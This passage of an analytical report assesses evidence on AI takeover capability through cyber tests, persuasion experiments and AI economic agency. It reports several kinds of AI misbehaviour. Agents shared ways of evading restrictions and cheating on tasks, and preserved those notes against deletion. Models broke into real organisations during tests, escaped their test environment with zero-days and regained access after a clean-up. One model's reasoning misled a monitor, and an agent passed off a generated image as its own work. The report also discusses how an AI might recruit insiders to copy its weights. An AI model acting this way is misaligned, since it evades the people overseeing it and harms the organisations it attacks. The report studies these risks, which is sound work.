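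Another case looks more like persistence. 极客公园's *互联网最古老的恐惧，被AI复活了* (2026), a Chinese article about a Reuters investigation, describes how OpenAI agents made more than 15,000 edits to a German wiki for programmers to share ways of cheating on tasks and getting around OpenAI's restrictions. When the site's administrators began deleting the pages in alphabetical order in June, agents created backups. One directed readers to a page whose name began with "ZZZ", which the administrators would reach last. The agents were preserving their notes, and their weights presumably never left the cloud computers that OpenAI uses. But the notes could help later agents continue after an earlier one had stopped, which is part of what a surviving copy would achieve.

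The lack of a known case is only mildly reassuring. The public learned of the agents' activity on the wiki only in September, though administrators were deleting the agents' pages in June and OpenAI knew about the activity for weeks without announcing it. A slow replicator on badly secured television boxes would have no administrator to notice it.

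## Cyber capability: tests and real break-ins

An AI system that copies itself needs computers, and unless it can pay for them, it has to break in. Hacking could also help a takeover in other ways, such as stealing money or reaching the controls of a power grid. It is also the ability whose test results can best be compared with real events, because in 2026 models from four companies entered the systems of real organisations during tests.

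### From puzzles to real software

The simplest tests are isolated puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. A tester hides secret text on a deliberately insecure machine, and the model has to retrieve it. These puzzles are now too easy for leading models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 96.7% of a set of 63 puzzles selected from those an earlier model had rarely solved.

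*How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes the same problem with the institute's own puzzles. In February 2026, AISI estimated that models' 80% time horizon on cyber tasks had been doubling every 4.7 months. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend, but nobody can tell by how much, because AISI has only six puzzles that would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt.

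Exploit-writing benchmarks are harder. An exploit is code that uses a software flaw to do something the software's owner has not allowed. Older tests mostly required proof that a flaw existed, but Anthropic points out that this doesn't show an attacker could cause harm with it. ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code, and scores how close the model gets to full control of the program. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Astra scored 100%.

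Some of that score may reflect memory. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then used a different, older one from memory. OpenAI therefore built a second set of tasks from flaws disclosed after the model's training data ended. Astra again did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol, and it found and used two previously unknown flaws, called zero-days because defenders have had no time to fix them.

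UK AISI uses two simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges, to test whether a model can carry out a whole attack. A later version of Mythos Preview completed the 32-step attack on the first in six of ten attempts, and the attack on the second in three of ten. No model had completed the second before. The networks are small, and the model starts with a foothold inside. According to UK AISI, they also have no active defenders and no penalty for setting off an alarm.

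The hardest tests use real products with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, compares Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol on 226 such tests, on longer simulated attacks, and on 22 smaller tasks.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Real products: easy | 14% | 63% |
| Real products: medium | 15% | 30% |
| Real products: hard | 17% | 39% |
| Real products: elite | 0% | 0% |
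| Long simulated attacks | 27% | 59% |
| Small tasks: finding and exploiting flaws | 85% | 100% |
| Small tasks: attacking a simulated network | 94% | 100% |
| Small tasks: evasion | 51% | 52% |

In June, Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 36.7% on the long simulated attacks. Astra improved across a broad range of skills but hardly at all in evasion, which is probably the most important of these skills for an intruder trying to keep its access. The evasion score comes from only a few tasks, so it is weak evidence of a lasting limit.

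### What "High" and "Critical" mean

OpenAI uses such results to assign each model a level of cyber capability, which determines the safeguards it needs. A "High" model removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets or by automating the discovery and use of flaws that matter in practice. A model reaches the next level, "Critical", if it can turn unknown flaws into working attacks on many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can invent and carry out a new strategy against such targets given only a broad goal.

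OpenAI first treated a model as High in February 2026. In July it gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same rating, because the model could pursue flaws for days but never produced a complete attack on well-protected software. OpenAI thought the main bottleneck was judging which leads to pursue further. Less than two months later, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached Critical.

The strongest evidence for that rating came from experiments in which OpenAI's experts supervised Astra but gave it no ideas. Astra had the software's source code and up to 64 helper agents. It built a working attack on a widely used browser in 29 hours, though the experts found that this version of the browser lacked some of the usual protections. Astra then adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. It also gained full control of a well-protected operating system from an ordinary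 user's account within 12 hours.

Irregular, by contrast, saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets (those with every protection in place). The two testers may have had different standards for "hardened", or Astra may have needed the long runs and many helpers that OpenAI gave it.

Astra's progress is also relevant to AI's weakness at strategy, because choosing which leads to pursue takes judgement, and the models improved at it quickly. But a program can check whether an exploit works, and it can't do the same for a political plan.

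Both of OpenAI's levels concern the ability to break into systems. A model can reach Critical without being able to stay hidden, keep what it has taken or gain any influence from it. The rating is strong evidence that a criminal with unrestricted access to the model could do great damage, but much weaker evidence of takeover capability.

### How big a jump Mythos was

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, and some sceptics thought the company was exaggerating. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) distinguishes two skills that people had conflated in this debate. On an index of about 15 benchmarks, which mostly test exploit writing, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. Mythos 5 did modestly better.

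The evidence about finding flaws was less clear. Across 21 large organisations, newly reported serious flaws were 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in free use of its models to organisations that joined Project Glasswing, its programme for securing important software. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if anyone had spent as much on searching.

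The best check was curl, a heavily audited program whose maintainers had already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concluded that Mythos Preview's advantage in finding flaws was probably mostly that it raised fewer false alarms and better judged which flaws were serious.

This is a measurable advance in speed and skill, and it undermines the claim that Mythos was only marketing. But a seven-month lead is modest in a field where abilities double several times in two years, and other developers soon caught up.

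### Break-ins during tests

In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records for similar cases. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes three, and Anthropic added a fourth in September. In each, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left internet access on.

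| Model | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outside systems in January after it was unable to abort its task | Anthropic found the records in August |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name, and reached several hundred rows of data | No run stopped because the target was real |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 real systems installed, then entered a security company's database | Automatic checks removed the software after about an hour |
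| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | The model stopped once it concluded that the target was real |

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' values, but it partly retracted this in September. It found that the models had tended to explain away evidence that they were on the real internet, and that Mythos 5 continued its attack in most reruns until the evidence was unambiguous. These findings matter for predicting what models will do, but what the models believed makes little difference to the incidents as evidence of ability, because the systems they entered were real.

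The methods were mostly basic. Anthropic found that Claude had not needed to exploit any complex flaws in the three cases it described in July. But the runs lasted 10 to 34 hours each, and the two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July hadn't noticed anything.

OpenAI's models showed more skill. OpenAI (2026) reports that they used zero-days to escape their test environment and again inside Hugging Face, and concludes that the abilities seen in tests apply in the real world. Meta and Google later confirmed break-ins by their own models, as reported in *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google’s AI* (The Indian Express, 2026).

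AISI's *Incident Report* describes another incident, in tests where the institute had deliberately given agents internet access. Schneier (2026) quotes its figures in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*: in 10 of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, and Mythos 5 took 17 of them. The institute's technical report, which Willison (2026) quotes, describes these attempts as unsuccessful and reports no known harm.

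### What carried over from the tests

The break-ins show that models can hack outside artificial environments. The models entered the working systems of real companies that had not prepared for them, and nobody told the models which flaws to use.

They also provide a rough check on whether the models with the best test scores are involved in the worst break-ins. OpenAI's case fits, since one of the models involved was unreleased and more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's cases fit less well. In July, the company thought Opus 4.7 had caused the most serious impact, though it was the weakest of the three models identified by then. The internal research model was about as capable as Mythos 5 but stopped its attack, although it continued in most reruns. The harm a model did depended heavily on what it happened to find, whether it stopped, and how well the target was protected.

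The tests may also have made OpenAI's models look weaker than they were. On 9 July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol could not carry out complete attacks on well-protected targets without help. Two days later, a group of models that included Sol broke into Hugging Face. Both can be true, because the unreleased model may have done the difficult part and Hugging Face may have been easier to attack than the test targets. But the July rating would have been a very poor forecast of what OpenAI's models did that month.

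Some security professionals are more sceptical. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that the Hugging Face case was more about poor containment than a new kind of attacker, and that long-established security basics still decide the outcome. This describes the Claude incidents well, since ordinary precautions would probably have kept the models out. It is less convincing about Hugging Face, because no company can patch a flaw that nobody knows about, although a company can still limit what an intruder reaches and notice the intrusion quickly.

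### Getting in and staying in

*OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and shut the models out two days after they got in, before it knew whose they were. That is much faster than the ten-day median that Air and colleagues cite for detecting an intruder. In the British case, Pinsent Masons report that AISI ended its tests, isolated the affected systems and cut off access to the models later the same day.

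OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that many agents cooperated inside the company's own research network and regained internet access within days of a clean-up. The staff running the clean-up did not yet understand what the agents had been doing, so it was not a determined attempt to remove them. Still, this episode comes closest of all these cases to agents resisting removal, so it would be too reassuring to summarize the cases by saying the agents were easily removed.

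The concerned camp can also point out that Claude had no reason to stay. According to Anthropic, its models never pursued anything beyond the exercise they had been given and did not try to hide what they had done. An agent that leaves when its task is over does not show how long it could have stayed. Anthropic discovered the January break-in only in August, which suggests that an intruder trying to stay could sometimes have done so for months.

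But all of these models ran on computers that their developers or testers could switch off, so none could have lasted without copying itself to other computers. The break-ins did not test the ability to do that, and Astra's Critical rating doesn't cover it.

Turning access into control is even harder. An intruder can take a bank's files and money, but it cannot make staff keep following instructions from the bank's computers once they know about the intrusion. Blackmail is a more plausible route, because an intruder that could credibly threaten to shut down a hospital might get people to comply. None of the models in these incidents is known to have tried anything like this.

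Staff will be less of an obstacle if institutions let programs approve loans or dispatch trucks without human approval, because whoever controls the program then controls the decision.

### Defenders with the same tools

A model that finds software flaws is as useful to defenders as to attackers. Anthropic set up Project Glasswing to help defenders, and Epoch AI reports that one member, Palo Alto Networks, got the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 was better at finding and fixing flaws than at using them in real attacks. It warned that this advantage might narrow as models improved, and Astra's exploit scores suggest that it has.

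After finding a flaw, defenders have to confirm that it is real, write a fix and get everyone to install it. In Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026), Palo Alto Networks reports that about 30% of the flaws its AI models identified were false alarms, although the rate fell as the models learned about the company's software. Attackers can skip most of this work, because they don't need a fix and can test an exploit by trying it.

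According to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches...* (2026), researchers found two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, in audits that used OpenAI and Google models. PHP's developers issued emergency fixes on 21 October 2026. Word of the flaws had leaked early, and according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026), organisations including the BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October, attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK found no reports of mass attacks (*PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, 2026).

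Defenders seem to have won that race, and AI helped them get a head start. But the case also shows how many institutions depend on the same software. If a hostile AI system had found the flaws and kept them secret, it could have tried to break into a large share of the world's websites before anyone else knew about them. This would be a better starting point for a takeover than any single break-in, because a company can recover from an attack far more easily when its suppliers and bank are still working.

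Restricted releases give chosen defenders early access to the best models, but the head start is short. In AISI's tests in 2025, open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the best closed ones at hacking, and the gap later narrowed, though that comparison did not include the jump to Mythos. Restrictions can also leave other defenders worse equipped than the intruder. Hugging Face used open models to investigate its break-in, and Willison sees the case as the strongest argument yet that unequal access harms security.

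Karnofsky's caveat that AI defenders help only if they stay on the human side also has some experimental support. Anthropic tested whether its monitoring systems would have caught the three incidents it disclosed in July. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed Mythos 5's behaviour, because the model's reasoning convinced the monitor that everything was simulated. This was a mistake rather than collusion, but it shows that a defending AI can adopt the attacking AI's false beliefs. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, caught the behaviour reliably.

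### Which cyber events would be stronger evidence

The size of a theft is a poor guide to AI cyber capability. In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, and the FBI blamed North Korea (The Record, *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...*, 2026). A Futurism report on Binance's investigation describes months of preparation, including fake job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), the security executive Ori Segal argues that the AI tool belonged to Binance and that the attackers could have done everything else without AI.

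If Segal is right, the theft shows that companies are giving AI tools dangerous amounts of access, but it is almost no evidence of what an AI system could do by itself. Even a theft planned entirely by AI would have shown only an ability to get money, which is useful for a takeover but far from sufficient. This may be why the 2023 forecasters thought deadly AI-assisted cyberattacks would hardly change their estimates of catastrophe.

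Stronger evidence would come from events that are likely if AI systems are close to takeover capability and unlikely otherwise. The table lists some in rough order of strength.

| Event | Known case by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents use unknown flaws to enter a real company without human direction | Yes, at Hugging Face |
| Agents regain access after a clean-up by staff who don't fully understand the intrusion | Yes, inside OpenAI |
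| Agents keep their access for weeks while defenders who know about them try to remove them | None |
| Agents continue after their developer has switched off every copy it controls | None |
| Agents use their access to make a government or large company give up something important, and people cannot reverse it | None |

Two events in the table have happened, and both would have been surprising a year earlier. The next one would be a much bigger step, because the agents would face people trying to stop them. In any such case, investigators would need the agents' logs to establish how much a person had planned, which is still disputed in the Binance case.

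Testers can learn more without waiting for a real intrusion. AISI is adding active defences to its ranges, and it could report how long an agent keeps its access after defenders discover it. That would be more informative about takeover than another perfect score on an exploit benchmark.

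## Persuasion experiments and political influence

Persuasion would give an AI system what Bales calls power *over* people, without robots, weapons or stolen servers. Breaking into a bank's computers wouldn't make the staff obey the system, but if it could change their minds, they might do what it wanted without a break-in. This idea predates most of the evidence. *Artificial Influence* (2023), an early analysis of AI persuasion, notes that spending on political advertising before the 2020 US election exceeded $14 billion, which gives some sense of how much people who want power value influence over opinion.

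An AI system might use persuasion to shift enough public opinion to decide elections and laws. It might also win over a few insiders who control something important. Nearly all the experiments concern persuading the public.

### Chatbots that change minds

In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues found that conversations with GPT-4 reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, including ones about vaccines and the moon landings, for at least two months. This was surprising because such beliefs are reputed to be hard to change. In 2025, Francesco Salvi and colleagues found that when GPT-4 had some personal information about the person it was debating and could tailor its arguments, it was more likely than a human opponent to increase that person's agreement, though the human debaters had no financial reason to try hard.

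In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who were paid for persuading successfully. The 1,242 participants included 354 persuaders, who tried to talk quiz takers into a right or wrong answer. Quiz takers chose the answer Claude argued for 67.5% of the time, compared with 59.9% for the paid humans. The gap was wider for wrong answers (45.7% against 35.4%), though quiz takers still resisted most of those attempts.

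Elections are a harder test because many voters have firm loyalties. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek et al., 2025) reports experiments run around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. Three to five exchanges with a chatbot that argued for one of the two leading candidates moved people's preferences towards that candidate by more than political advertising usually does. About a third of the effect remained more than a month later. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so it is unclear how well the result applies to a real campaign (Nature Asia, 2025).

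*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) found that chatbots and campaign videos were about equally persuasive in two surveys with more than 10,000 participants. In the first survey, both raised support for an immigration policy by about 13 percentage points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later.

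The two results are compatible. Chen and colleagues showed people the videos in the same survey, with instructions to pay attention, whereas Lin and colleagues compared their chatbots with the typical effects of adverts. Chen and colleagues also told their chatbots to build rapport, as door-to-door canvassers do, and later research suggests this is a poor strategy for AI.

### Against experts

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest comparison with skilled humans. In its first three experiments, people in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human persuader, and rated it again. The table gives the average shift in points relative to a control group that chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

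| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they caused | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | About 3 hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional fundraising canvassers | A week's notice of the topics | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite competitive debaters | About 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
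| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | A further 8 hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions, and the best performers in every group except the ordinary workers could win £1,000. Among people who initially opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to a human, depending on the group.

This is a milestone, and it is evidence against the view that chatbots looked persuasive only because researchers had compared them with unmotivated amateurs. But the advantage came from speed. The AI systems wrote 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When the researchers held AI to human lengths and speeds, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. A human-level persuader that writes very quickly is useful to anyone running a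 campaign, but it is less alarming than the systems in many takeover stories, which understand people's weaknesses better than any human does.

Most of the effect also faded. In September 2026 the researchers recontacted participants from these three experiments, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero.

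### What makes a chatbot persuasive, and what it costs

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) provided the best evidence that year on what makes AI models persuasive. It analysed more than 91,000 persuasive conversations between UK adults and 19 models, covering 707 political issues. In the table below, "post-training" means the further training a model gets after it has learned from a large body of text.

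| Change to the AI | Gain in persuasion, in points |
|---|---|
| Newer post-training of the same model, GPT-4o | 3.5 |
| Picking the most promising of 12 or more draft replies (open-weight models) | 2.3 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence | 2.3 |
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| Information about the person | 0.4 |

The changes that increased persuasion most tended to work by adding more checkable claims to the conversation. Each additional claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Storytelling and moral appeals helped less, and models told to imitate canvassers' listening techniques were less persuasive than models told only to be as persuasive as they could.

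Researchers disagree about how much more persuasive models will become as they improve. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment in which more capable models were much more persuasive, while weaker ones sometimes hardened people's original views. The conflicting findings can both be right, because general capability depends on post-training as well as size, so size alone is a poor guide to the risk. For example, picking among draft replies made a small open-weight model that can run on a laptop about as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

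Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to rely on information, its share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%. They estimated that an AI designed for maximum persuasion would shift opinion by 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed, and that about 30% of its claims would be inaccurate. The falsehoods don't seem to have caused the extra persuasion, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive. But they didn't hurt the model either. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relation between the number of false claims a persuader made and whether people felt it had lied to them.

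### From a conversation to votes

None of these experiments had to find an audience, because the researchers paid people to take part. Chen and colleagues measured what happens without a captive audience. They bought adverts on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 users who saw the advert, 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages, or about 0.9%. The researchers then calculated what would happen if 130 million American adults saw it:

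Votes changed = adults reached × share who hold the conversation × lasting change in support

130,000,000 × 0.0088 × 0.05 ≈ 57,000

That is about one vote for every 2,300 adults who see the advert. It could decide a very close election if the votes were in the right places, but it is far from control of a country.

Even this figure is probably too high. It is based on the assumptions that everyone who changed their mind about one policy would also change their vote, and that chatbots work as well on the public as on survey participants. It also uses the effect after five weeks. If only 14% of the immediate effect remains after most of a year, as in the 2026 follow-up, the initial 13 points fall to 1.8 and the total falls to about 21,000 votes.

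The same study is often cited as evidence that AI persuasion is cheaper than advertising, but that comparison depends on an assumption about how well adverts work outside a survey. Chen and colleagues put the cost per persuaded voter at $48–74 for chatbots and $100 for video adverts. They assumed that adverts in the real world have only 1% of the effect they have in a survey, which was the lowest estimate among the 12 experts they consulted, and they made no such reduction for chatbots. The median estimate was 14%. With that figure, adverts cost about $7 per persuaded voter, and chatbots are more expensive even if they lose none of their effect outside the survey.

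The main constraint is finding people willing to spend several minutes arguing about politics with an AI, rather than money. At the prices the researchers paid, all the conversations in the worked example would cost roughly $4 million, a trivial amount compared with US campaign spending.

An AI system that people already use would not have this problem. Hundreds of millions of people talk to chatbots every week, sometimes about politics. As an invented example, suppose a tenth of those 130 million adults discussed an election with an assistant that secretly favoured one side, and 1.8% of them stayed persuaded. That would yield about 234,000 votes, eleven times as many as the adverts after the same decay. But an assistant that argued as openly as the chatbots in the experiments would soon attract attention, because journalists and rival companies could ask it the same questions. A subtler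 slant would be harder to notice but would presumably persuade fewer people.

The calculation also assumes that nobody argues for the opposing view, as was the case in these experiments, but in an election the rival campaign can use AI too. Even the concerned forecasters of 2023 thought an AI was very unlikely to sway a democratic election on its own initiative by 2030, and experiments since then give little reason to think this has become easy.

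### From agreement to action

Gaining power requires getting people to act, and people who agree with a chatbot may not act on its behalf. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) asked 14,779 UK adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. People whom an AI had tried to persuade were more likely to sign than people who had talked to an AI about something neutral, by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 points in the other.

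These effects are large, but across 15 versions of the first experiment, the number of signatures a version produced was almost unrelated to how much it changed opinions (the correlation was 0.05). Supplying information was among the best ways to change attitudes but the worst of eight ways to get a signature. A model's score on a test of opinion change is therefore a poor proxy even for its ability to get people to sign a petition.

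The extra signatures also came mainly from people who already supported the cause. Few people support an AI takeover, but an AI system could still mobilize people without revealing that aim. It could urge them to act on views they already held, such as opposition to a particular regulation, whenever that suited it.

AI persuasion can also increase small donations. In the 2026 comparison with experts, the researchers gave participants a £1 bonus and the chance to donate it to Save the Children. Claude Opus 4.6 raised the average donation by 21 pence, while professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

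*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) defines manipulation as influence that bypasses a person's ability to reason. The researchers tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, with tasks about public policy, investments and food supplements. A comparison group read cards with one-sided arguments. The model was most effective on investments, where it changed how people allocated a hypothetical sum and made them more willing to stake a small bonus. It was least effective on supplements, and results in India differed from those in the other two countries.

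In the policy task, 30.3% of the model's messages used manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, when the researchers told it to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when they gave it only a hidden goal. Yet the model was no more successful when told to manipulate, and appeals to fear and guilt were even associated with less change in belief. Here too, propensity didn't track capability, so counting a model's manipulative remarks doesn't measure its influence.

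People gave up little by doing any of these things. An official who helps an AI system evade its controls might lose a career or go to prison, and researchers can't ethically test whether a chatbot could persuade someone to take that risk. Romance scams are perhaps the closest real-world evidence. Digital Watch's *AI misuse exposed as OpenAI details global disinformation and scam networks* describes a fake dating agency in Cambodia that targeted young men in Indonesia. The criminals used automated chatbots to keep conversations going and wrote some prompts by hand. The case suggests that a chatbot can help sustain an attachment that costs someone money, but people chose the victims and ran the scheme.

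Political leaders keep followers for years, but the experiments mostly measure a single conversation between strangers. Chen and colleagues expect chatbots to become more persuasive as users come to trust them and grow emotionally attached, though they did not test this. Liu and colleagues found that Claude's influence waned with repeated attempts during a quiz, but Claude was steering people towards the wrong answer about half the time, so they had good reason to stop listening. An assistant that gave reliable advice for years before making one harmful request would give people no such warning. Neither result shows how emotional reliance would affect a person's judgement.

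### What influence operations have achieved

Governments have been using AI to try to persuade the public for some time. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had banned accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes how the Russian operators set up a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation. The Iranian operators invented seven Western journalists and published nearly 100 articles under their names, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (The Straits Times, 2026).

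According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian accounts seem to have used ChatGPT mostly to write reports for their superiors. This was a less dramatic role than the headlines suggested. The accounts' users boasted in these reports of false stories in news outlets and, in one case, a response from a member of the European Parliament. OpenAI found that stories placed in established media seemed to reach more people than posts from fake social media accounts.

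An earlier Russian campaign, which OpenAI exposed in August, promoted a supposed expert community called the International Burke Institute. Constantinescu (2026), in *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts in influence operation*, reports that 34 of the 36 institute articles OpenAI checked were copied from elsewhere online, and that the campaign had little reach overall. In February, OpenAI had similarly concluded that the impact of a Russian network called Rybar depended more on its accounts' reach and on coordination than on AI-written content.

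These cases support the sceptics' view that access to an audience matters more than the quality of the argument. They are weak evidence of how persuasive AI could be at its best, because the operators mainly used it for writing and office work, and OpenAI can report only the campaigns it detects. Covert operations and political campaigns have reportedly begun using AI for two-way conversations, which the experiments suggest would be more effective than posts.

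The fake research centre is more relevant to takeover than any of the propaganda. It recruited local people who, as far as OpenAI could tell, did their research in good faith and didn't know they were working for Russia. The operators only had to offer ordinary work under a false name, without converting anyone to their cause. An AI system with some money could plausibly do the same. Karnofsky's scenario, in which AI systems get people to do physical work for them, depends much more on this kind of deception than on mass persuasion.

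### A few well-placed people

People concerned about AI takeover can reply that average effects across thousands of survey participants are the wrong measure, because an AI system might need to persuade only one engineer to copy its weights or one manager to approve its access to a server. In their 2026 comparison with experts, Hackenburg and colleagues raise a related worry that AI systems with harmful goals could sway the people who audit them. This remains a hypothesis, since none of the experiments tested whether AI could persuade insiders to help it.

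An average persuasion effect is a poor guide to how easily the most persuadable person in an organisation could be swayed, and an AI system might need only one helper. But each attempt to recruit one risks being reported. Suppose, using invented figures, that each employee has a 1% chance of agreeing to help and a 5% chance of reporting the approach, and that one report ends the plan. The AI system then has at most a one in six chance of finding a helper before someone reports it. If it could pick out people with a 10% chance of agreeing and the same 5% chance of reporting, its chance would rise to as much as two in three.

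The outcome therefore depends on choosing the right person, but the published experiments assigned people to persuaders at random. Personal information helped the models only slightly in the 2025 experiments, which is mildly reassuring. However, those models had little more than a person's stated opinions and a few facts such as age and party, whereas an assistant that reads a company's email would have information about who was in debt or angry with the boss. An AI system could also approach people under a false identity, so anyone who reported the approach would lead investigators to a fictitious recruiter. Many organisations already require two people to approve anything important, though, which protects them against human spies and would also hinder an AI system.

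OpenAI no longer tracks persuasion among the severe risks in its safety framework. That decision is easier to defend for elections than for the persuasion of insiders, mostly because there is hardly any evidence on insiders. Companies could begin to collect some, since many already send their staff fake scam emails to see who clicks. With the staff's general consent, a company could let an AI system spend several months trying to persuade employees to break a harmless rule, and record how many complied, how many reported it, and how long the first report took.

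## AI agents as economic actors

An AI system that failed to persuade people to help it might still be able to pay them. AI companies pay for the computers their models run on, so a model that had escaped from its developer would have to pay for its own, as well as for online services and any physical work it wanted done. People concerned about takeover therefore watch for AI agents that earn, hold and spend money.

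Economic independence takes four abilities, and having one doesn't imply having the others. The first is doing paid work, which means producing something a customer will buy. The second is running a business, which also requires finding customers, setting prices and dealing with suppliers for months. The third is holding assets, which means controlling money or property. The fourth is keeping those assets when an owner, a court or a thief tries to take them. A drug dealer, for example, can run a very profitable business but lose everything when the police freeze his accounts. Takeover depends most on keeping assets, which researchers have hardly tested.

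There are better tests of paid work and business, and several of the early failures are out of date.

| Test | What the AI does | First result | Later result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Completes real freelance projects | 2.5% accepted (2025) | 15.8% accepted (July 2026) |
| GDPval | Does set tasks from 44 occupations | About 48% as good as a professional's work (2025) | Up to 86% on the published tasks, 65% on newer ones (2026) |
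| Epoch AI's trial | Does the research group's own work | Failed every task (February 2026) | None of six models met the standard for staff (November 2026) |
| Vending-Bench 2 | Runs a simulated vending business for a year | Best balance about $5,500 (2025) | $11,182, in a version with rivals (August 2026) |
| Project Vend | Runs a real shop in an office | Lost money (June 2025) | Few loss-making weeks (December 2025) |
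| AI Village | Pursues shared goals online with other agents | About $2,000 raised for charity (2025) | No comparable figure |

### Doing paid work

The Remote Labor Index is the closest of these tests to an ordinary market. As the Center for AI Safety explains in *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an agent gets a real commission, such as redesigning an engagement ring or animating a one-minute advert for a tree-care company. It passes only if human judges find its work at least as good as what a paid professional delivered.

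Claude Fable 5 has the highest score so far, 15.8%, about twice that of Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. For one commission, it used an image generator to make the attractive picture of a bathroom that it submitted, although its actual 3D model was malformed. An automated judge was much more lenient than people and gave GPT-5.5 17.9%. If clients also come to rely on AI to check what they buy, agents could earn more than their work is worth.

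A higher score doesn't necessarily mean a higher profit. If clients pay only for work they accept, the price an agent needs is:

Break-even price = cost of one attempt ÷ chance that the client accepts it

The testers let Fable 5 spend up to $150 per project and Opus 4.8 up to $50. If they always spent the full amount, Fable 5 would have to charge about $950 to break even, and Opus 4.8 about $600. The professionals charged roughly $630 on average. At that price, Opus 4.8, the weaker model, would just about cover its costs, while Fable 5 would lose money. Actual costs would be lower because many projects don't use the whole budget, and an agent could turn down commissions it was likely to fail.

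The Center for AI Safety also tried to calculate time horizons from the index but couldn't, because models did no worse on projects that had taken professionals longer. A 40-hour time horizon in programming is therefore a poor guide to which freelance jobs an agent could do to support itself.

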